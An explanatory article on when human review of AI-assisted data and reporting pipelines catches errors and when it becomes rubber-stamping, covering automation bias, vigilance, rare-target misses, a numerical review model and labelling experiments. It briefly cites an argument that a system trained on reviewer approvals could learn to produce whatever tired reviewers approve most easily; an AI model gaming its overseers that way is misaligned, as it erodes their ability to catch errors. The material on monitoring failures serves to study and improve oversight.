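# Human review of AI-assisted data and reporting pipelines: when it catches errors and when it becomes rubber-stamping

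## Where people check AI output in data and reporting work

In human review of AI-assisted data work, a person checks or approves an AI system's output before an organisation uses or publishes it. The system may have copied figures from documents, sorted records into categories, run a calculation, drafted a report or generated synthetic data (artificial records that can stand in for confidential ones). This arrangement is commonly called a "human in the loop".

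Reviewers are rubber-stamping when they approve outputs without the scrutiny that would reveal an error. This can go unnoticed because a rubber-stamped output looks the same as one that was carefully checked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a human overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Whether a check catches errors depends a good deal on where in the process it takes place and what the reviewer can see at that point.

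### One report, five stages

A hypothetical housing agency publishes a quarterly report on repairs to its homes. Forty local offices each send in a PDF of their figures and a file of repair requests in the tenants' own words, and an AI system does most of the work of turning these into the report. This kind of work is now ordinary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists document processing among the jobs that organisations already give to AI agents.

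| Stage | What the AI system does | A mistake it might make | What would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Copies figures from each PDF into one table | Takes last quarter's column for one office | The PDF, next to the extracted figure |
| Clean and label | Removes duplicates; marks each request "urgent" or "routine" | Marks a flat without heating as routine | The tenant's words and the labelling rules |
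| Analyse | Writes and runs code for totals and waiting times | Counts unfinished repairs as a wait of zero days | The code, and a hand calculation on a few records |
| Draft | Writes text around the tables | Credits shorter waits to a new contractor, without evidence | The tables, and someone who knows the contractors |
| Publish | Loads tables and text onto the website | Loads an older version of a table | The approved file, next to the live page |

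A person can step in at any of these stages, but mistakes are harder to see at later ones. Suppose one office had 130 repairs this quarter and 310 last quarter, and the system copies the 310. A reviewer with the PDF open beside the table can spot this in seconds. One stage later, the extra 180 repairs are part of a national total of 9,480, which they raise by about 2 per cent. In the draft, the sentence about the total matches the table, so even a careful reader who compares the two will confirm the wrong number. The mistake is now an escaped error, one that is still in the output after review, and probably only going back to the source will expose it.

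Software can do some of this checking, such as testing whether the office figures add up to the total, but it cannot easily test whether a new contractor really shortened the waits. Reid and colleagues observe that agents work best where a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, as in software engineering, and that they struggle where verification takes a qualified practitioner's judgement. So if an organisation automates every check it can, people will tend to be left with the hard ones.

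### Four forms of review

Checking every item looks like the most thorough form of review. At the labelling stage, this usually means pre-annotation, in which the machine fills in a suggested label and the reviewer accepts or corrects it. At twenty seconds each, checking 9,300 repair requests takes about 52 hours. The reviewer also sees the machine's label before forming a view, and Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring here, the tendency to agree more with a suggestion seen before making up one's own mind.

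Many organisations therefore check only flagged items. Software flags records that look doubtful, perhaps because a value falls outside its normal range or the model's confidence score is low. Selective editing, a version of this from official statistics, sends a person the records whose possible errors would most change the published result. Errors in unflagged records go unseen. The 310 in the example might well go unflagged, since it is a plausible number of repairs for that office and was the true one three months earlier. Confidence scores are a weak safeguard on their own because, as Reid and colleagues note, the confidence that large language models (the technology behind current chatbots and agents) report is frequently inaccurate.

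Someone, typically senior, also signs off on the finished draft. This person can judge whether the conclusions follow from the tables and whether the draft fits what they know of the agency, but they usually have only the draft to work from. They may also assume that a well-written draft contains good data. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that the content was accurate.

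Finally, a person can monitor a pipeline that runs by itself and stop it if necessary. This approach suits AI agents, but it depends on the monitor keeping up. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Developers can make the agent wait for approval at checkpoints, but then the person is back to reviewing items one by one, with actions instead of records. As one alternative, Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a coherent piece of work and then showing all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side.

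Most pipelines mix these forms of review. When an organisation describes its figures as "human reviewed", the form matters, because signing off the draft gives almost no protection against an extraction error.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and draws on psychology, law, philosophy and engineering to derive four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable "epistemic access" (roughly, the means of knowing what is going on), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

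In the housing agency, epistemic access means having the PDF open and knowing how to read it. A reviewer who does not know that the offices print two quarters side by side will not think to look for a swapped column. Access also takes time. Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that control-room operators running an industrial plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An executive who opens the quarterly report on the afternoon of publication has had no such preparation.

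Reviewers have causal power if their rejection of an output stands. They lack it if the report will go out at five o'clock whatever they find. Their intentions depend partly on what the organisation rewards. A labelling clerk whose bonus depends on records per hour, for example, loses money by taking time to make corrections. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody who benefits from an output's approval be the one to approve it.

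These conditions come from argument and synthesis, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how many errors it will miss if one of them isn't met. But they do rule out some arrangements, such as review without the source, since even a conscientious reviewer can't check an extracted figure without it.

### Automation bias, complacency, fatigue and loss of skill

Concern about inattentive checking is much older than language models. Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and left a person to watch for trouble. She found it ironic that designers who thought people unreliable still left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she wrote that people can stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. She also expected operators to monitor poorly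 once the automatic system had worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but she remarked that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are".

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that seems to work well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over one's own checking or over contrary evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk accepts the label "routine" for a repair request even though the tenant has written that the heating is off. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a duplicate record with no warning next to it.

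Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

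Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. An aid can thus raise total accuracy while making people worse at catching the aid's own errors, which are the ones a human reviewer is there to catch.

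The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Their general scepticism evidently did not lead them to check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up study of 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, which bears on the common practice in reporting work of adding a second reviewer. Instructing participants to verify every directive made no significant difference, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each one. Teaching people explicitly about the two types of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. The participants were undergraduates pressing buttons in a simulator, and the second crew member also had multiplication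 problems to do, so the numbers should not be applied directly to an accounts department. Still, the results are a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that a second signature doubles the protection.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both effects in experts as well as novices.

Approval fatigue, the newer term, has become common with AI agents and means the decline in scrutiny when a person faces many approval requests, most of them sound. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who click through prompts until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The number of requests alone can cause this, even in users who have little faith in the system. Mitchell and colleagues also argue, though the effect has not yet been measured, that if developers treat approvals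 as evidence of success and train on them, the system will learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve most easily.

The remaining failure mode, loss of skill, develops more slowly. Bainbridge pointed out that experienced operators may lose their skills if they spend long enough only monitoring. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The parallel in the housing agency is an analyst who has never built the quarterly table from the PDFs and so does not know where errors usually occur.

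In the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted labelling task, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about effort is a concern for pre-annotation, where accepting a label often takes one click and changing it takes several. They also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI help had fallen by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. They are cautious about the evidence on skill loss, which is recent and includes few long-term studies.

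### Skipped, impossible and inattentive review

A wrong figure can reach the public despite a human check in three quite different ways, so blaming automation bias, as people tend to do, is often premature.

The review may have been skipped. The director of the housing agency signs without opening the file, or the pipeline publishes before anyone has looked. In either case, the organisation did not follow its own rule, which explains the failure without any theory of attention.

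Sometimes a person does the review but has no way to catch the error. A director may read every line of the draft, compare each sentence with its table and still approve a wrong total, because the PDF that would reveal the error is on a server in a local office. Bainbridge described an extreme case, in which engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people can, then ask a person to confirm that those decisions are right. That monitor has been "given an impossible task" and can at best say whether the results look acceptable.

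The review may also have been inattentive. The clerk has the tenant's message and the suggested label on one screen, has enough time and knows the rules, but clicks "accept" anyway. Skitka's experiment is an example, since reliable gauges were in view throughout. Even this kind of failure may have two causes, which Skitka set out to separate in later studies. People may fail to look at the contrary evidence, or they may see it but trust the machine more.

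A useful test is whether a competent, attentive person with the same materials and the same amount of time would have found the error. If not, training the reviewer or urging more care won't help, and the organisation has to change what the reviewer sees or where in the pipeline the check happens. The test includes time because time pressure can make an impossible review look careless. With a target of 400 labels an hour, for example, a clerk has nine seconds for each label and has to skim to meet the target.

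An approval log that records only a name and a time looks much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator also needs to know which documents the reviewer had, whether they opened them, and how long they spent.

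## How much a reviewer can catch, worked out in numbers

Suppose a clerk at the housing agency has the PDFs open, has enough time to use them, and wants to do the job well. Whether her checking improves the table still depends on three numbers. The error rate, p, is the share of entries that are wrong before she starts. Her catch rate, h, is the share of those wrong entries that she identifies. Her false correction rate, f, is the share of correct entries that she flags or changes.

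### When review makes a table worse

Out of all the entries, the clerk catches a share p × h and misses a share p × (1 − h), which are the escaped errors. She also spoils a share (1 − p) × f that were right. This assumes that she properly fixes every error she catches and that every right entry she flags ends up wrong. The error rate was p before she began and is p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × f afterwards, so her review lowers the number of errors only if

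p × h > (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the table has 1,000 entries, and the clerk catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones but makes 3 per cent of the right ones wrong.

| | 2% of entries wrong | 20% of entries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 20 | 200 |
| Errors fixed | 12 | 120 |
| Errors that escape | 8 | 80 |
| Right entries spoiled | 29.4 | 24 |
| Errors after review | 37.4 | 104 |
| Break-even f | 1.2% | 15% |

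When 2 per cent of the entries are wrong, she nearly doubles the number of errors. There are 49 right entries for every wrong one, so even with a false correction rate (f) of 3 per cent, she spoils more entries than she fixes. To break even, she would have to keep f down to p × h / (1 − p), or about 1.2 per cent. When 20 per cent are wrong, she removes almost half the errors with the same h and f. At those rates, she adds more errors than she removes whenever the share of wrong entries is below f / (h + f), or about 4.8 per cent.

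When an organisation buys a better AI system, a review step that was well worth having when the old system got a fifth of its entries wrong can become harmful, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

The assumption that the clerk spoils every correct entry she flags is pessimistic, though. In the 2 per cent case she flags about 41 entries, 29 of which were already correct. If she checks the PDF before changing anything, and so spoils only a tenth of those 29, the table ends up with about 11 errors instead of 37. The assumption that she fixes every error she flags is optimistic, because a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another.

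The likely size of f depends on the work. A careful clerk should seldom change a correctly copied figure, because the right answer is in the PDF, but whether a slow leak is "urgent" is more debatable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the labelling experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, used emissions figures from company reports and counted both "undercorrection", when a reviewer overlooks a mistake, and "overcorrection", when a reviewer changes a correct suggestion. An organisation needs to measure overcorrection as well as the catch rate.

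### Time and the cost of an error

Checking also costs money. If c is the cost of checking one entry and L is the cost of publishing one error, review is worth paying for when

L × [p × h − (1 − p) × f] > c.

The clerk takes about five and a half hours to check 1,000 entries at 20 seconds each, which costs £167 at £30 an hour. If 20 per cent of the entries are wrong, she removes a net 96 errors, at about £1.70 each. If 2 per cent are wrong, even a clerk who never makes a correct entry wrong removes only 12, at about £14 each. The agency would presumably pay £14 to keep a wrong figure out of a national total, but perhaps not to fix the spelling of a street name.

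The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often false. Suppose the wrong entries are flats without heating marked "routine", and the entries the clerk spoils are dripping taps that she moves up to "urgent". In the 2 per cent case she fixes 12 entries and spoils about 29, so her review increases the number of errors. It still does more good than harm, before counting her time, if a missed heating failure is at least two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary urgent visit.

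Raising p in the queue also improves the result. Suppose that software can pick out 100 doubtful entries containing 15 of the 20 errors. The clerk fixes 9 of them and spoils 2 or 3 correct entries, so the full table ends up with about 14 errors for a tenth of the work. This is the appeal of checking only flagged items, and of selective editing, but the clerk never sees the five errors outside the queue.

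### Why approval rates do not expose rubber-stamping

Managers can easily count approvals, but the approval rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention when few entries are wrong. In the model, it equals 1 − p × h − (1 − p) × f. With 2 per cent of entries wrong and no false corrections, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent of entries, one who catches 60 per cent of errors approves 98.8 per cent, and one who reads nothing approves 100 per cent.

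False corrections can close even that gap. A clerk who rejects one entry in fifty at random approves 98 per cent, the same share as a perfect reviewer. But on average she will find only 0.4 errors out of 20, and she will flag about 20 correct entries.

Approving every entry in a single batch is weak evidence against a reviewer, because it can also happen by chance. In a batch of 100 entries, the perfect reviewer will approve everything about 13 per cent of the time, because the batch happens to contain no errors. The reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors will approve everything about 30 per cent of the time.

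A long unbroken run of approvals can show that a reviewer is missing errors, provided that the error rate is known from another source. At a 2 per cent error rate, the chance that 1,000 entries in a row are all correct is about two in a billion, so a reviewer who has approved all of them has almost certainly missed an error. But the agency can't work out the error rate from the approvals themselves. If the approval rate rises from 98 to 99 per cent, the AI system may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking carefully.

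To estimate h, somebody has to find the errors that the clerk approved. If she has caught 12 and a full recheck of her 988 approved entries turns up another 8, her catch rate is 12 out of 20. Small rechecks don't help much at low error rates, since a random sample of 100 approved entries has about a 42 per cent chance of containing none of the 8. The agency can also seed the queue with a known number of errors.

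### How attention changes over a shift

The calculations so far use a fixed h for the clerk, but research on vigilance suggests that h falls as she works.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the founding experiment. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators should work before a break, so he asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank white surface, one step every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times every 20 minutes. That is about one skip in 100 movements, comparable to a 1 per cent error rate.

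Performance fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it completely. In one version of the test, a telephone message after an hour urged participants to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In another, Mackworth told participants to be especially alert when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this instruction had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the improvement after the telephone message to the interruption and say that urging people to be attentive did nothing.

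The drop in accuracy is smaller than its reputation suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, puts it at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. Across many later tasks, performance reached its low point within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes. Detection was also worse when events came faster, even when the proportion of signals stayed the same. If this holds for data work, raising a clerk's target from 200 labels an hour to 400 could reduce the share of errors she catches as well as the time she spends on each label.

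Researchers disagree about what declines. They usually frame the question in signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. A clerk who starts missing more errors may have become worse at telling wrong entries from right ones (lower sensitivity), or she may still tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before flagging one (a stricter criterion).

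Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and the argument has continued since. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop paying attention for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other explanations. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that in the most recent studies of one type, stricter responding and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, but loss of sensitivity did not.

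The three explanations change h and f differently. If sensitivity drops, h can fall with no drop in f, which is plainly bad. A lapse lowers both in proportion. A clerk who daydreams through a quarter of the entries has an h of 45 per cent and an f of 2.25 per cent, which weakens the effect of her review, whether that effect was good or harmful.

A stricter criterion can reduce the total number of errors. The table below uses the same 1,000 entries with 20 errors and keeps the clerk's sensitivity constant, with the theory's standard assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread.

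| False correction rate | Catch rate | Errors fixed | Right entries spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 12.0 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| 1% | 42% | 8.5 | 9.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.2% | 23% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 17.4 |

Only the most reluctant version of the clerk ends up with fewer errors than the 20 she was given, and she misses more than three-quarters of those 20. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that participants may become more reluctant to report signals because experience has given them a more accurate idea of how rare signals are. This reluctance is reasonable when errors are rare and all equally harmful, but dangerous when missing an error does far more harm than spoiling a correct entry.

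### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The catch rate may also depend on p. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. The proposed explanation is that a long series of correct "nothing here" answers leads people to give up each search sooner.

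In the review model, this means that a more accurate AI system brings less benefit than it would if h were constant. If 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, an average of 0.7 errors escape when the clerk misses 7 per cent of them, and three escape when she misses 30 per cent. The more accurate system is still better, because 35 errors would escape if half the entries were wrong and she missed only 7 per cent. But the effect is a reason to doubt a catch rate measured on a test set full of errors.

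Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses were hasty keypresses. Twenty young adults searched 1,400 displays of everyday objects for a tool, typically answering in under three seconds. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10 per cent of tools when half the displays had one, 19 per cent when one in ten did and 31 per cent when one in fifty did. Those with it missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they had often seen the tool and answered "no" too quickly.

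Later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage did not support that explanation, because the option to correct did not remove the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different one, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. If it is right, an undo button will help only with the minority of misses that happen while the reviewer is concentrating.

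The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workflow over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as a single set. According to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the later reading. A test session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

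Medicine also provides contrary evidence. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices did not miss rarer targets more often, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

A particular kind of target can also be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A clerk who reliably finds misread digits might similarly miss a swapped column if she sees one only once or twice a year.

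As with vigilance, the false correction rate f probably rises and falls with the catch rate h. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms, so a lower h in the model should come with a lower f.

### From search displays to documents

These experiments involve pointers, photographs and X-rays, so their relevance to a table of repairs is open to question. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists the tasks in which researchers have found the rare-target effect, including searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images. In each of these tasks the target is in the display, whereas a reviewer can find an extraction error such as the 310 only by comparing the table with the PDF.

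Vigilance studies resemble data review even less. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that they use signals that appear and vanish, while a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A spreadsheet also stays in view. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* raises a related doubt about applying the findings to offices, since many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and demand little work. Results for more complex tasks are mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes people monitoring between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. It also describes an experiment in which monitoring three displays at once made the decline steeper.

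Shalev compares Mackworth's task to proofreading, remarking that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder in a long text. The analogy is plausible, but Mackworth did not test it.

Pace seems the most useful guide to how far the laboratory findings apply to other review work. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that fast responding explains misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They thought the comparison with baggage screeners, who spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, was somewhat closer but still tenuous. By that standard, a clerk who clicks "accept" on one label after another, or a user who approves an agent's requests as they pop up, is doing something fairly close to the laboratory task, unlike an analyst who spends an hour tracing totals back to their sources. It is reasonable to expect the clerk's h to fall as errors become rarer and the shift goes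 on, but the 7 and 30 per cent figures shouldn't be used in a staffing plan.

### What a second reviewer adds

Many organisations respond to a low catch rate by adding another reviewer. If two clerks each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, 16 per cent of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. Of 20 errors, 8 get past the first clerk and about 3 get past both.

Independence is a strong assumption when both see the same AI suggestion. Suppose that ten of the errors are misread digits, which each clerk catches 90 per cent of the time, and ten are last quarter's figures, which look plausible and which each catches 30 per cent of the time. Each clerk still catches 60 per cent overall. But both will miss about 5 of the 20, nearly all of them plausible figures. The second clerk finds 3 of the 8 errors that got past the first, where independence would predict almost 5. More generally, the share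 that both miss is

(1 − h)² + ρ × h × (1 − h),

where ρ is the correlation between the clerks' misses. It is zero if they are independent and one if they always miss the same errors. In this example it is about 0.4.

The agreement between the clerks then becomes misleading. Each finds 12 errors, 9 of which both find, so together they find 15. A standard estimate of the total from two independent searches multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. The agency would conclude that one error remains, when there are five. Similarly, Beck and colleagues say that labelling studies that measure quality by how often annotators agree may overstate it when the annotators have all seen the same pre-annotation. They also cite earlier work in which errors from pre-annotation were more systematic than errors from people labelling by themselves.

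There is little direct evidence on the size of ρ. In Skitka's study, pairs of students who shared one automated aid made as many errors as people working alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers tried to improve detection of rare targets by having two people search together, without success. In both cases the partners worked side by side, so the results may partly reflect their reliance on each other. Neither study gives a value of ρ for two clerks who check separately.

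The result also depends on the rule for combining two opinions. This example uses the earlier table, with 2 per cent of entries wrong, and assumes that the clerks are independent and each has an f of 3 per cent. If either clerk can change an entry alone, they leave about 3 of the original errors but spoil 58 right entries, so the table ends up with about three times as many errors as it had at the start. If both must agree on a change, they fix only about 7 errors but spoil fewer than one right entry, which leaves around 14 errors in all, fewer than at the start.

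An agency that wants a second reviewer to be worth the salary should look at which sources of error the two reviewers share. If the second clerk copies the figures from the PDFs before seeing the AI's version, she can still misread a page, but the AI's 310 will not have influenced her.

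## Experiments on checking figures, labels and analyses

The clerk's catch rate of 60 per cent and false correction rate of 3 per cent were only examples. To measure such rates, researchers need material whose right answers they already know, and they often create it by planting errors themselves. Their experiments cover three of the housing agency's stages: extracting figures, labelling records and running analyses.

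### Checking a figure against its source

The experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closest to the extraction stage. US residents hired through the crowdwork site Prolific looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a single figure, such as a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020 (those from travel, suppliers and other indirect sources), and participants had to say whether it was right. They read that an AI had supplied the figures, but the researchers had chosen them all, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. The table and the rules for a valid figure were on the same screen, so participants did not have to search for the source.

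The researchers randomly varied three conditions, producing eight groups (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong figures and three correct ones.

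Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. That is a modest score, because rejecting every figure would have given four out of seven, or 57 per cent. Some figures were far harder to judge than others.

| Figure shown | Share of participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as one with confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
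| Number that broke the rules for a valid figure | 31% |
| Correct number that took specialist knowledge to recognise | 21% |

Participants did fairly well when they only had to match a number to a table cell. This kind of check can catch errors like the housing agency's 310, a real figure from the wrong quarter. But nearly one in four participants accepted such an error even though the correct figure was in the same table.

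Participants did much worse when they had to apply the rules. For example, a valid figure had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes. Although these rules were at the bottom of every screen, about seven in ten participants accepted a figure that broke them.

The 21 per cent comes from a single table in a BlackBerry report. The figure participants checked was correct, but nearly four in five rejected it. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, "market-based" and "location-based". A clerk who is excellent at catching misread digits might therefore do harm when checking figures that depend on definitions.

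### Why extra effort did not lower accuracy

The *International AI Safety Report* cites the finding that participants who had to type the right value accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark a figure as incorrect. But the participants who had to type the value also rejected fewer correct figures. Their raw accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

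The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything, much like the stricter criterion in the vigilance research. People may also have rejected fewer figures because looking up the right value in the table sometimes showed them that the AI's figure was correct. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

The abstract published in *Harvard Data Science Review* gives the same sample size and main findings for Beck and colleagues' study as the preprint. It drops the preprint's claim that the typing requirement "reduced human engagement" and describes only what participants did, which was to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong suggestions. Both abstracts omit that false corrections also fell and that accuracy was maintained. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably conclude that the requirement made the checking worse.

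Whether it did depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless change. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group flags. This would presumably bring back some false flags, but the second group could notice them while looking up the right value.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure of performance. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best, that the sum was too small, or that a place in the top tenth seemed out of reach. The first explanation is the most convincing for figures that required specialist knowledge, because offering a bonus doesn't help crowdworkers understand how companies account for electricity.

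The accuracy of the first three figures also made no difference. The researchers had expected early errors to make participants more careful and early accuracy to make them less so. They suggest that participants either judged each figure separately or held beliefs about AI that three examples could not change. Some participants may also have missed the early errors, and so had no reason to become more suspicious. Ten tables are too few to test for complacency.

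Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a six-question survey on AI and automation. The more sceptical half rejected more figures, both incorrect and correct ones, and were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference.

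The high proportion of errors also favoured the sceptics, because a habit of rejecting figures helps when four in seven are wrong. In a table with 2 per cent of entries wrong, the same habit could do more harm than good, so the finding is only weak evidence for hiring sceptics as reviewers. It is stronger evidence for not letting enthusiasts review alone. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may likewise overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems.

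Time spent on a figure was a poor indicator of how well it was reviewed. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. They also spent the same time on figures they judged well as on those they judged badly. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also made more false corrections. An approval log that records seconds per item could be used to identify reviewers who read nothing, but it would be little help in ranking the rest.

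### When a suggestion changes the label

An emissions figure usually has one correct value, but sensible people can disagree about whether a slow leak is "urgent". Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how model suggestions affect subjective judgements like this. They gave 410 crowdworkers excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, 200 excerpts in all. The workers marked which of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", applied to each excerpt. Five people labelled each one, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

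One group worked without help. The others saw labels from the language model GPT-4, shown as a list of suggested tags, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

GPT-4's suggestions did not make people faster, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with them took between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time.

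In most comparisons, people with suggestions nevertheless rated their understanding of the task and their confidence in their answers higher than people working alone did. They did no better or worse on simple comprehension questions mixed into the task.

The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's 40 per cent of the time without suggestions and 81 to 87 per cent of the time with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, all five people agreed with GPT-4's label 38 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent.

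This can change a published finding. Majorities of unassisted annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while majorities of those who had seen GPT-4's tags applied it to 19. From the same conversations, an analyst using the unassisted labels would have called it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, and one using the assisted labels would have called it one of the more common ones. In the housing agency, a change of model could also raise the share of repairs labeled "urgent" even if the condition of the homes stayed the same.

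Scoring a model against reviewed labels also makes it look better than it is. Researchers often use F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its output was identical in both comparisons, but people who saw its suggestions chose labels closer to its own. An organisation that judges its AI by how seldom reviewers change its labels will get a similarly inflated result.

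Some of this may not be error. Even without suggestions, people agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree, and a suggested tag may have reminded some of them of a label that did apply. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people (0.47 and 0.44), so the two models may share an interpretation of the labels that differs from people's. If so, checking one model's labels against another's would not reveal the difference.

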